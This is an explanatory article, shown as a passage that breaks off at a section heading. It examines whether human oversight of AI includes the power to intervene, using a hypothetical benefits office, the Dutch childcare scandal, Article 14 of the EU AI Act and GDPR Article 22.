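# When human oversight of AI means seeing decisions but not being able to change them

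## What is the difference between seeing an AI decision and being able to change it?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people, called overseers, monitor an AI system that makes or shapes decisions about others, and act when it goes wrong. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires this oversight for high-risk systems, which fall into categories such as hiring or public benefits and carry the Act's strictest duties. Overseers need visibility, meaning access to the system's outputs, logs, explanations, metrics and alerts. They also need a power to intervene, meaning the ability to change what the system does, or what follows from its output, before or after it takes effect. An organisation can give overseers extensive visibility without giving them any power to intervene.

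A hypothetical benefits office pays housing support and uses an AI system to score every claim for the risk of error or fraud. When a score passes a threshold, the system suspends the payment. The case officer who oversees the system can see each score, the reasons for it, a log of the system's actions and a dashboard of the week's suspensions. She can also write comments on each case. One day the system suspends a family's payment because two households have claimed from the same address. The officer knows that the landlord split the building into two flats last year and that both claims are sound. She writes this in the comment box, and the software saves it in the log. But no colleague reads the comment and no rule in the system uses it, so the family doesn't receive its rent money.

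The days from Tuesday to Friday are the intervention window, the time between when an overseer could notice a problem and when nobody can prevent its effect. During the window, the officer would need to override the system, which means replacing its output with a different decision. After Friday, somebody would have to reverse the suspension, which means undoing a decision that has already taken effect. The officer can do neither. If the software has no such function, the fault may lie with the provider, the AI Act's word for whoever develops a system and puts it on the market or into service. If the function exists but the officer's account has no permission to use it, the fault may lie with the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority (here the benefits office).

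The power to review an AI decision can be separated from the power to change it, as the benefits office shows, but people have often treated the two as one. Ananny and Crawford's *Seeing without knowing*, a critique of transparency as a route to accountability, notes that writers sometimes equate being able to see a system with being able to know how it works and govern it. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, calls review and intervention "inseparable" because a person who sees something going wrong has to be able to react. He means this as a demand on designers, and he notes that some existing processes fail it. AI-assisted systems for identifying social fraud, for example, can bring automatic consequences for people while no human decision-maker is able to step in.

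### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. On their account, an overseer who fails to meet any one of four conditions cannot do this reliably and is therefore ineffective. The overseer needs causal power (some available action would avert the risk), epistemic access (they know about the risk and the action), self-control (they are capable of carrying out the action) and fitting intentions (they want to carry it out).

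Causal power is "the power to establish a sufficient causal connection" to the relevant part of the world. The overseer must be able to change the system or at least its effects, and how much depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button or manual controls. For a tool that recommends university applicants, Sterz and colleagues think it might be enough that the overseer can disregard a recommendation and pass the problem on to the provider. A stop button alone might do little for the benefits office. It would have to bring the system to a safe state, in which the halt itself causes no harm, and the family would be no better off if the software were switched off but every suspension stayed in place.

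The officer has none of these kinds of causal power. She could telephone the family and urge them to appeal, which might well help, but the office did not make that part of her role, and whether it works depends on other people. Within the role she is what Sterz and colleagues call a "mere observer", and they say plainly that this is not enough, because such a person can watch a risk come about but cannot reduce it.

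The comment box makes her position harder to recognise. It is a pseudo-option, a control that seems to let a person influence a system but makes no relevant difference. Sterz and colleagues give two examples, a stop button that malfunctions and a setting in which the person's actions have no effect by default. The box is like the second, since the software itself works. They distinguish pseudo-options from real options that are unattractive. If the officer could lift a suspension by filling in a four-page form and defending it to her manager, she would have causal power, but using it would take a lot of effort. The office could fix that by simplifying the process, but to fix the comment box it would have to let comments affect the suspension.

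Controls that do nothing are common in everyday life. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) mention fake buttons at pedestrian crossings and "close door" buttons in lifts, and test how much satisfaction such a control produces. They had 762 people, from a probability sample of US adults, browse a Twitter feed with no control setting, a working one, or a "popularity" slider that actually put the posts in random order. Vaccaro and colleagues had earlier found that a similar slider made people more satisfied with their feed. Hsu and colleagues found a much smaller rise, and only among people who used the slider. A follow-up with 123 Twitter users found the same small effect.

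A social media feed is very different from a benefits office, and the participants in the experiment weren't responsible for anyone else's rent. But Hsu and colleagues point out that many social media settings have effects that are vague, delayed or impossible to verify, which is also true of the comment box. Unless someone tells the officer what happened to her comments, she can't tell whether they are being ignored or will be read later.

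Epistemic access means having sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of what the system is doing, what the risks are, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. The officer meets this standard because she knows that the suspension is wrong and why. But she knows this because she remembered that the building now holds two flats. The screen showed only information from the system, which made the suspension look reasonable. Whether more information from the system helps people catch mistakes is an empirical question, complicated by automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of checking for oneself.

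Sterz and colleagues define self-control as the overseer's ability to decide on any course of action open to them and follow through with it. A person may lack it because they haven't slept, or because their job is so uneventful that a normal mind would wander. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles. The officer might easily lack self-control if she had scrolled through four hundred correct suspensions before reaching the wrong one. Her manager could find out with a seeded error, a known mistake placed among the real cases to measure whether reviewers catch it.

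To have fitting intentions, the overseer must want to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other interests. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides the results whenever people of colour rank highly. This person has power, knowledge and self-control, but makes things worse. Indifference and conflicts of interest are milder failures. The case officer took the trouble to write her comment, so her intentions seem fitting. That might change if the office judged her by how much money the suspensions saved.

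Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. They call an overseer effective if she is effective enough for the context, and they deliberately leave open how much that is. This limits their account, because a regulator cannot use the definition to settle a borderline case. The officer's case is not borderline, because she has no power over the outcome and any plausible threshold would require some.

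The account also bears on blame, because Sterz and colleagues adopt the view that a person is morally responsible for something if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control with respect to it. On this view, the officer is not morally responsible for preventing the wrongful suspension, because she lacks the power to do so, even if the office's paperwork names her as the overseer. They warn against applying this directly to law, where definitions of responsibility vary. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) consider the most serious danger of poorly designed oversight to be that it assigns people the responsibility to prevent harm without giving them the agency to do so, and creates an illusion of human control.

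### Power without information

An override button would not be enough either if the officer had no grounds for pressing it. The Dutch tax authorities had a similar arrangement for childcare benefits. From 2013 they used a "risk classification model" that gave each application points for several dozen risk factors and added them up. Applications with low scores went through automatically, while those with the highest scores went to a civil servant for manual review. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the civil servant could label an application fraudulent but received no information about why the system had scored it so high.

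One factor was Dutch citizenship, and applicants without it received higher scores. A reviewer who saw that nationality had raised a score could have discounted the score or raised an alarm. But the Dutch reviewers saw only a high score and had to work out for themselves what might be wrong with the file. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had causal power, at least over the fraud label, but lacked epistemic access.

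The wider scandal, in which the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud, led the Dutch cabinet to resign in January 2021. Amnesty International does not blame the model alone. The rules were harsh, a family could lose a lot of money over a missing signature, and the tax authorities had to show that their fraud detection recovered enough money to pay for itself. An explanation beside each score would not have changed any of this. The case is good evidence that a human reviewer with formal power can fail to protect people, but weaker evidence about how much difference better information alone would have made.

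The Global Privacy Assembly (2025), the international forum of data protection authorities, has since set a demanding standard. Its resolution on automated decisions holds that oversight requires access to all information relevant to the decision. Sterz and colleagues require only that the overseer know enough. Gaube and colleagues divide the problem into information and action. Relevant information must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. The overseer must then have the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and an intervention that addresses the risk must be feasible at that moment. The Dutch reviewers did not have the relevant information available. The invented officer meets the conditions on information but finds that no intervention exists.

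### Gates, switches and viewers

Engineers and lawyers often say that an automated process has a human "in the loop" or "on the loop", but they use these phrases inconsistently. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose looking at what the person causes instead of where the person is in relation to the loop.

Baum and Laux define a human as in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A human is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can intervene to prevent, modify or override them. If the benefits system prepared a suspension and waited for the officer's approval, she would be in the loop. If it suspended the payment unless she vetoed the suspension by Friday, she would be on the loop. An older, influential scale of automation levels treats these designs as adjacent steps, levels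 five and six, but Baum and Laux see a difference in kind. If the officer is off sick, the family still gets paid under the approval design, while under the veto design the suspension goes ahead.

Baum and Laux then sort the switches by timing. In the synchronous mode, a person can intervene before an individual decision takes effect. If the office released suspensions only after a weekly batch review, the arrangement would still be synchronous, because the review would come before the suspensions took effect. In the asynchronous mode, the person looks at daily logs or weekly audits and corrects the system's future behaviour, for instance by adjusting its parameters. This is a form of retrospective review, the examination of decisions after they have taken effect. In the anticipatory mode, a person sets the limits of permissible behaviour in advance and revises them with experience. Their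 example is emergency braking in an autonomous car, which happens too fast for anyone to correct in the moment, although someone may be able to adjust the brakes' sensitivity beforehand.

The same officer could occupy any of these positions, depending on how the office set things up:

| Arrangement in the benefits office | The officer's role | What she can do for the family between Tuesday and Friday |
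|---|---|---|
| No suspension takes effect until she approves it | In the loop (gate) | Withhold approval |
| Suspensions take effect on Friday unless she lifts them | On the loop, synchronous | Lift the suspension |
| She reviews last month's suspensions and can change the address rule | On the loop, asynchronous | Nothing, though later claimants may benefit |
| She sets and revises the conditions under which the system may suspend | On the loop, anticipatory | Nothing, though a better rule might have spared them |
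| She reads everything and comments, and nobody acts on the comments | Neither | Nothing |

Back payment is an everyday remedy that fits this scheme awkwardly. Suppose that on the following Monday the officer could pay the family what it had missed. This would not be synchronous correction, because the decision has already taken effect. It also falls outside Baum and Laux's definition of asynchronous correction, which is aimed at the system's future behaviour, because a back payment to one family doesn't change that behaviour. The payment could count as synchronous if "the decision" covered a whole month's entitlement, and Baum and Laux accept that classification depends on where one draws such boundaries. Sterz and colleagues handle the case more simply by listing the reversal of faulty decisions among the ways an overseer can influence a system.

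The officer in the original example, in the bottom row, is neither a gate nor a switch. The system suspends payments without her, and nothing she can do in her role alters a suspension. Yet to an onlooker she looks just like a human on the loop. Baum and Laux describe the classic case as a person watching a dashboard who can intervene immediately, and an onlooker would still see the person and the dashboard if the ability to intervene were removed.

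Good overseers spend most of their time not intervening, and Baum and Laux do not think that time is idle. An overseer who could have stopped a decision vouches for it by letting it through, because she would have prevented a defective one. The case officer cannot vouch for the suspension in this way, because it would have gone ahead whether or not it was sound. She therefore falls outside Baum and Laux's definition of a human overseer, who must be systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor the system consciously and to intervene so as to reduce its risks substantially.

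Requiring an officer to approve every suspension does not guarantee that she oversees them. If she clicks "approve" without reading, no suspension can happen without her, but she oversees none of them. Manheim and Homewood (2025) make a similar complaint in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, saying that including a human to tick a box puts "a veneer of human oversight" on an essentially automated process.

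### Oversight with and without control

Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight. They define control as operational and technical measures that work before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. Oversight either takes place after the fact or belongs to policy and governance, and it aims to detect failures, remedy them, and create incentives to avoid them in future. The two overlap in what Manheim and Homewood call preventative oversight. One example is red-teaming, in which testers attack a system before its release to find its faults. Another is an alarm that alerts a person to an anomaly while there is still time to act. They note that prevention ultimately requires control in both cases, because finding a fault does not remove it.

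By this vocabulary, the case officer carries out passive oversight. She detects a failure and a record of it survives, but she lacks control. Baum and Laux would not call her an overseer at all, though the disagreement is partly about words. They would consider an officer who lifted the suspension on Wednesday a model overseer, while Manheim and Homewood would say that her oversight had triggered a control.

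The looser usage is also established outside AI. Manheim and Homewood draw on Cullen and Brennan, who studied company boards in 2017 and found that some definitions treated control, monitoring and oversight as interchangeable. Cullen and Brennan defined control as including the capacity to start, constrain or end an action, and oversight as observing what others do, whether or not an intervention follows. That definition of oversight may suit a board of directors, which has managers under it who can intervene, but it suits the benefits office badly because there is nobody between the officer and the software to do so.

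Most recent definitions of human oversight written for AI include the power to intervene. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, defines human oversight as active involvement in monitoring a system and evaluating its decisions, together with "the ability to intervene if necessary". EDPS (2025) cites Sterz and colleagues for this definition, but theirs is less strict. They wrote that an overseer supervises a system "typically with the authority to influence" it, which allows for an overseer who lacks that authority and is therefore ineffective.

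Gaube and colleagues also require both monitoring and intervention. Their list of interventions includes flagging a case, escalating a decision, correcting an output and halting a process, but they add that the capacity to intervene depends on having the control or causal influence to carry the intervention through. The officer's comment doesn't meet that condition, though a flag that reached someone who could lift the suspension would. Someone who quotes the list without the condition could wrongly count the comment as "flagging a case".

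So when an office writes "a case officer provides human oversight of all suspensions", the statement is true as Cullen and Brennan use the word "oversight". But a reader who has the data protection supervisor's definition in mind will think somebody could have restored the family's payment before Friday.

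## Does Article 14 of the EU AI Act require a power to intervene?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on the more convincing reading, requires a power to intervene, and the arrangement in the benefits office would probably break the law. Providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and the Act lists overriding an output and stopping the system among the abilities those people need. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the authority to carry it out. But the text has qualifications that a reluctant provider could use, and it divides the work between the provider and the deployer, each of which may assume that the other has dealt with it. These requirements do not apply to benefits systems until 2 December 2027.

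The office's system would count as high-risk. Annex III of the Act, which lists the high-risk uses, covers systems that public authorities use to decide whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or revoke them. The system would still be high-risk with a case officer involved. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), only a system's intended purpose determines whether it falls within Annex III, and a person's involvement doesn't change that purpose. The provider and deployer owe human oversight because the system is high-risk.

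Article 6(3) allows an exemption for systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task. The human role can help to show that the task is narrow. But in the Commission's view, a provider can't qualify for the exemption just by requiring human involvement, and a system that profiles people can never qualify. Software that scores families for fraud and then stops their payments is unlikely to be exempt.

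The European Commission published these guidelines for comment on 19 May 2026 and appears not to have adopted a final version by early December. Even a final version wouldn't be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines also cover only classification. The Commission plans separate guidance on the requirements for high-risk systems, so a provider who wants to know what Article 14 requires has to start from its text.

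### The text of Article 14

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the provision as it stood on 27 July 2026, has five paragraphs. The first four apply to every high-risk system, and the fifth adds a rule for remote biometric identification.

The basic duty, in paragraph 1, is that providers must design and develop a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Enqvist (2023), in *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, described the proposed version as the first general and "sharp worded" oversight requirement for AI in European law. The requirement is less precise than that suggests, because the Act doesn't define "effectively". Sterz and colleagues read the word as setting a threshold, so the measures a provider chooses must together be capable of reducing risk to some minimum degree.

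Under paragraph 2, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether they arise from a system's intended use or from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The paragraph emphasises risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. For example, the provider of the benefits software might have tested its accuracy thoroughly and still know that it will wrongly suspend some claims, and oversight is supposed to deal with those errors.

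Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In the benefits office, a "lift suspension" button would be a built-in measure. A rule that a senior officer checks every suspension by Thursday would be a measure for the deployer, but the provider would have to identify it before selling the software.

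Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

| Point in 14(4) | What overseers must be able to do | What this gives them | The case officer's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Visibility | Has scores, a log and a dashboard |
| (b) | Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Awareness of automation bias | Depends on her training |
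| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | Visibility | Sees the reasons for each score |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Power over a decision | Cannot lift a suspension |
| (e) | Intervene in its operation, or stop it in a safe state | Power over the system | Has no such control |

Sterz and colleagues sort the list in much the same way. They match (a) and (c) to epistemic access, and (d) and (e) to causal power and self-control. They find (b) out of place, since automation bias is only one of many psychological effects that can spoil an overseer's judgement. They also think the list is uneven, because a stop button is concrete while "understanding a system's limitations" is open to many readings. The list mentions the system's output but never its input, which may matter just as much. The case officer knew that the landlord had divided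 the building, a fact about the input that she could not have learned by interpreting scores, however skilfully.

The verbs in point (d) describe different powers. Being able to disregard an output is enough when the system only makes recommendations, because a recommendation has no effect until a person adopts it. The benefits software imposes suspensions itself, so the officer would need to be able to override or reverse one. Point (e) wouldn't replace that power, since stopping the software doesn't necessarily lift a suspension it has already made.

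### Could visibility alone be enough?

A provider who wanted to sell the benefits software with no way to lift a suspension could find some support in this wording. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" applies to every measure listed in paragraph 4, and Sterz and colleagues accept that a high-risk system may not need all of them, depending on the case. The provider could argue that an override is disproportionate for housing support, because a family can appeal and receive its money later.

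The provider could also rely on the word "enabled". Article 14 obliges it to deliver a system that makes certain actions possible, but not to ensure that anyone takes them. Paragraph 3 allows measures that the deployer carries out, so the provider might supply an excellent dashboard and leave intervention to the office's own procedures. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, wrote that the proposed Act addressed the competence of overseers but gave little guidance on how to make oversight effective and left developers' duties underdefined.

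These arguments give a provider some choice among measures, but they don't justify leaving out every measure that could change an outcome. The list in paragraph 4 implements paragraphs 1 to 3, so proportionality can't justify less than the effective oversight that paragraph 1 requires. Proportionality also doesn't clearly favour the provider here, because paragraph 3 calls for stronger measures when risk and autonomy are greater. This software acts without waiting for anyone and can leave a family unable to pay its rent.

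Visibility alone is even harder to reconcile with the aim in paragraph 2, because watching a wrongful suspension take effect neither prevents nor minimises the harm. The provider might answer that the office's logs help it improve the next version, which protects later claimants. But the logs help only if somebody reads them and changes the software, so the provider's example also depends on a person with the power to intervene.

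Other parts of the Act also suggest that overseers must be able to intervene. Recital 73, in the explanatory preamble, envisages systems that respond to their human operators, and mechanisms that help overseers decide whether, when and how to intervene. Recitals don't create duties, though courts use them to interpret the articles. Article 26(2), which is binding, requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The requirement for authority suggests that overseers are expected to do more than observe.

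The history of the text also favours a power to intervene. In 2020, before it proposed the Act, the Commission published a White Paper with examples of human oversight, none of which consisted only of watching. Griesel and Matschak (2025) observe in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* that all of the examples involved intensive intervention. In one, an output takes effect only after a person has reviewed and validated it. In another, it takes effect at once, but a person reviews it afterwards and can revise it. The Commission also suggested monitoring with the ability to correct or disable the system in real time, and limits built in at the design stage that make the system hand a decision over to a person. However, a White Paper isn't law, and the examples weren't exhaustive.

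More recent writers mostly agree that Article 14 requires a power to intervene, though their reasoning differs. Baum and Laux read "effectively overseen" as requiring a human overseer, which they define as someone able to intervene. Melanie Fink, a professor of European law, organises the requirements around the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment, according to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026). Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), goes furthest. Its guide to Article 14 describes points (d) and (e) as the requirements that "absolutely determine the level of human oversight". The guide isn't binding, and AESIA wrote it to give companies practical help until European standards are ready.

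So the case for requiring some power to intervene is much stronger than the case against it. Article 14 is less clear about how much power is required and who must hold it. It sets no time limit. An officer who could restore the payment only on the following Monday would be able to "reverse" the output, though the family would already have missed its rent. A court could find that this falls short of effective oversight, but it would have to base that finding on the general aim in paragraph 2.

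Article 14 also leaves unclear whether the person who sees a problem must be able to fix it. It refers to the "natural persons" who carry out oversight, in the plural. The benefits office could let case officers flag suspensions and a team leader lift them. Together they would arguably have every ability on the list if the team leader read the flags by Thursday, but not if she read them once a month.

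Sterz and colleagues expect the courts to decide much of what Article 14 requires. European standards may help, but the researchers warn that Article 14(4) is too vague to give the bodies that write those standards much guidance. A company could follow such a standard faithfully and still have a judge find its oversight ineffective.

### Does a person have to approve each decision?

Article 14(5) requires advance approval in one area, remote biometric identification. These systems identify people from a distance, for instance by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. In Baum and Laux's terms, both people are in the loop, because the deployer may not act without their confirmation.

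The double-check requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. The rest of Article 14 still applies, so an officer working alone at the border should be able to disregard a match or stop the system.

Article 14 probably doesn't require a person to approve every decision of every high-risk system, since lawmakers wrote an approval requirement for biometric matches and left it out of the other paragraphs. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of how large a payment courts will enforce when it was promised in case of a bad outcome, says that Article 14 does not require a human to be present, only that a human be able to override. On this view, the benefits software could go on suspending payments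 automatically, as long as somebody could lift a suspension.

AESIA is stricter. It says a person must be present at some point in the process, and for high-risk uses it usually recommends that a person validate each action, even when there are a great many. In one of its examples, a system proposes how much aid to give families at risk of social exclusion, and a public official has to check each proposal against the family's economic and social information before the amount becomes final. An office that followed this advice would hold every suspension until the case officer approved it.

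AESIA doesn't particularly recommend having a human on the loop in high-risk cases, because some effects on people's rights are hard to reverse. But Baum and Laux think well-run on-the-loop oversight may protect people better than the mere human presence that Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, seems at first sight to require. They disagree partly because they define "on the loop" differently. AESIA uses it for intervention after the system has acted, whereas Baum and Laux also include the power to veto a decision before it takes effect.

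But AESIA worries about decisions that take effect before anyone has looked at them, whereas Baum and Laux worry about people who approve decisions without looking. The text of Article 14 supports Baum and Laux on what the law requires. For benefits, following AESIA's advice may still be safer, because a missed check would then delay a suspension rather than the money a family needs for rent.

AESIA also wants every high-risk system to have a mechanism for immediate deactivation, whatever its level of autonomy. This goes further than Article 14(4)(e), which is subject to proportionality and allows "a similar procedure" instead of a stop button. AESIA pairs the mechanism with a continuity plan so that the organisation can restore the process afterwards. A benefits office would need such a plan, because families would still be waiting for their money while the software was off.

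Some overseers can change a system's general behaviour but not its individual decisions. The legal commentary *Human oversight of AI systems*, published by In Principle, gives the example of software that decides on employees' pay rises. Nobody examines the individual decisions, and the overseers only make sure that the overall results don't breach a defined level of parity. They might well be able to correct an unfair pattern. But point (d) refers to a decision "in any particular situation", which suggests that someone should be able to step in when one employee's rise is plainly wrong. The qualification "as appropriate" makes it hard to be certain.

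A similar question arises when people set limits for a system before it acts. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) defends this kind of oversight for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and maps it onto the measures in Article 14(4). The paper finds the approach compatible with the Act at first sight and suggests that the deployer could be responsible under Article 26 for planning it. But a limit set in advance would not help a family whose case nobody had foreseen, unless someone could also intervene later.

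### When the button exists but nobody may press it

Suppose the provider supplies a working "lift suspension" button and explains it in the manual. The benefits office installs the software but gives its case officers read-only accounts, and no other employee has permission to use the button. An inspector who examined only the product would find a working override, but the family would still lose its rent.

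The Act splits responsibility in a way that makes this possible. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the provider is responsible for designing and developing a system that people can oversee, and the deployer for organising the oversight. AESIA divides responsibility the same way. The provider implements the technical mechanisms, and the deployer decides how much autonomy to give the system in its own work.

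In the case of the unused button, the provider has probably done its part, but the office hasn't. An officer whose account can't lift a suspension lacks, in practice, the authority that Article 26(2) requires. The office might object that its staff handbook authorises her to "challenge any suspension". The Act doesn't define authority, so this argument might succeed. But Sterz and colleagues read Article 26(2) as requiring causal power, and the handbook doesn't give her that power if her challenge has no effect in the software.

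Apart from the provider's design duties, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) identifies only one explicit obligation about oversight: competent people with the right knowledge, training and authority must carry it out and take appropriate action when needed.

The Commission's 2021 proposal mentioned competence, training and authority only in its recitals, which are not binding. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) pointed out that deployers, then called "users", had no direct oversight duties and simply had to follow the provider's instructions. If a provider took the regulatory risk of writing undemanding instructions, the user would not be liable for weak oversight. An office that didn't let its staff intervene might have escaped liability by showing that the instructions never told it to let them. Sterz and colleagues recount that the Council and the Parliament later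 moved the references to competence, training and authority into the articles, and that defence is now much weaker.

The final Act did not restore one protection found in a leaked draft from before the 2021 proposal. That draft would have required providers to specify measures ensuring that overseers could decline to use a system or its output "without any reason to fear negative consequences", and would have required users to follow those measures. The Commission's proposal instead stressed the user's discretion in organising its own resources, and Article 26(3) of the final Act preserves a similar freedom. Point (d) still refers to deciding not to use the system in a particular situation, but does not mention possible consequences for the person who makes that decision.

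Suppose the officer's account lets her lift suspensions, but her manager reprimands her every time she does. She has the technical power and formal authority to intervene. The office might still be in breach, because Article 26(2) also requires "necessary support", but she would find this harder to argue than under the leaked draft. Fink describes a related problem among civil servants, who may be formally accountable for decisions made with AI but lack the time or understanding to influence them. Leiden University reports her as saying that this sets the human up for failure.

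The provider can also cause the gap by leaving the button out and writing in the manual that the deployer should "arrange human review of suspensions". Paragraph 3 allows this only if a deployer can appropriately implement the measure. The instruction might be good enough if the benefits office controls its own payment ledger, because an officer could pay the family from there. But if the software sends its suspensions straight to the payment system and accepts no corrections, the office's reviews can't help anyone, and the provider has tried to pass on a duty that only it could perform.

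AESIA recommends that deployers run acceptance tests before using a system, to check that it supports what the Act requires. An office would find either fault in a few minutes by asking a case officer to lift one trial suspension.

The duty on automation bias is also one-sided, since point (b) obliges only the provider to help overseers stay aware of it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* notes that its causes include organisational and motivational factors under the deployer's control. The provider can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer decides how much time an officer has for each case. AESIA tries to involve both by suggesting a "forced error" mode, which the provider builds and the deployer uses in training. The system deliberately proposes something wrong, such as an amount of aid that doesn't fit a family's income, and the official has to spot and correct it. AESIA would allow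 this only in test environments, so that no deliberate error could reach a real claimant.

### Keeping logs, giving information and suspending use

Much of what the case officer can see would exist even without Article 14. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions that cover, among other things, the oversight measures. Both duties concern visibility, so a provider could fulfil them and still sell a system that nobody could correct.

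Another reason to think Article 14 requires more than logs and explanations is that it would otherwise add very little to Articles 12 and 13, and its points (d) and (e) would add nothing.

Logs can at least show whether overseers have any influence. AESIA recommends recording both the action the system proposed or carried out in each case and the action the responsible person finally took. In the benefits office, the two would match every time. That alone wouldn't prove that the officers were powerless, because they might have agreed with every suspension. But it would be strong evidence if there were also many logged comments saying that particular suspensions were wrong.

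Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system's operation. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider or distributor and the supervisory authority, and suspend use of the system. This is both a power to intervene and a duty to use it, but it belongs to the organisation and applies to the whole system. One mistaken suspension by the system might not trigger the duty, though a run of them in divided buildings could well do so.

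Even then, suspending use of the software wouldn't necessarily restore the payments it had already stopped. Article 26(5) works more like a product recall than an override. It also depends on information reaching somebody who can act. The officer's comment could have been the first sign of a pattern, but in the example it stayed in a log that nobody read.

### When the duties begin

Article 14 was due to apply to systems in Annex III, including those for public benefits, from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment, postponed that date to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the date for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

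Late standards were one reason for the delay. The law presumes that a system meets a requirement if it conforms to the corresponding harmonised European standard, so companies had been waiting for the standards before deciding how to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published a first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The others, including the one that covers human oversight, were still in development.

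In the meantime, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* points to the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. It introduces duties to disclose evidence, and in some circumstances courts will presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the damage. This may help people injured by a faulty AI system. It would do little for the family in the example, because the directive covers harm such as injury, property damage and lost data, and a missed benefit payment is a purely financial loss.

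Older systems may have much longer to comply. According to the European Commission's May 2026 draft, the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 only if their design changes significantly after that date. The cut-off may have moved with the other dates, since the draft came out before the amendment took effect. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A benefits office that bought its software in 2025 and never changed it much could therefore keep its comment box until August 2030, when Article 14 would apply.

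## How do other laws tell a real decision-maker from an onlooker?

Under most other laws, the test is whether a person had the authority to change a decision, and one court has also wanted evidence that somebody used that authority. The most important of these laws is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It has applied since 2018, so the benefits office can't wait until 2030 to comply. Article 14 of the AI Act requires systems that people can oversee, whereas Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", so a court has to work out whether the people around a system took any part in its decisions.

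Article 22 covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Article 22 is worded as a "right" of the person concerned, but in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) the Court of Justice of the EU interpreted it as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

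Suspending a family's housing support clearly has a legal effect. The *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), from the EU's data protection authorities (the Article 29 Working Party), give the denial of housing benefit as an example. It is harder to say whether a suspension is "solely" automated when a case officer reads every one.

### Why a token check doesn't count

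Under the guidelines, human involvement counts only if it is meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal used almost the same words in a 2023 ruling on Uber.

The Article 29 Working Party gives the example of an employee who routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result. These decisions are still solely automated, because they would have been the same without the employee. Otherwise, any organisation could avoid Article 22 by having someone approve every decision. But a decision is not solely automated if the system in effect makes a recommendation, which a person reviews alongside other factors before deciding.

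The case officer fails this test because she has no authority to change the decision, even though she knows about the two flats and so considers more of the relevant data than the software does. The suspensions are therefore solely automated, however carefully she reads them.

National law could still authorise them, and the GDPR's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as a possible reason. But such a law must contain safeguards. According to the CJEU, these include at least the family's right to obtain human intervention, give its point of view and challenge the decision. The office would then need somebody who could lift a suspension when a family asked. This would help the family in the example only if it knew to ask and got an answer by Friday, and Article 22 sets no deadline.

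Giving the officer a veto might not take the suspensions outside Article 22 either. She would have authority over every case, but it is hard to see how she would be involved in a decision if she never opened the file. Baum and Laux observe that lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a human in the loop, which they consider structurally different from the oversight in Article 14. On that reading, a well-run veto could satisfy Article 14 while many of the suspensions remained solely automated under the GDPR.

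### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

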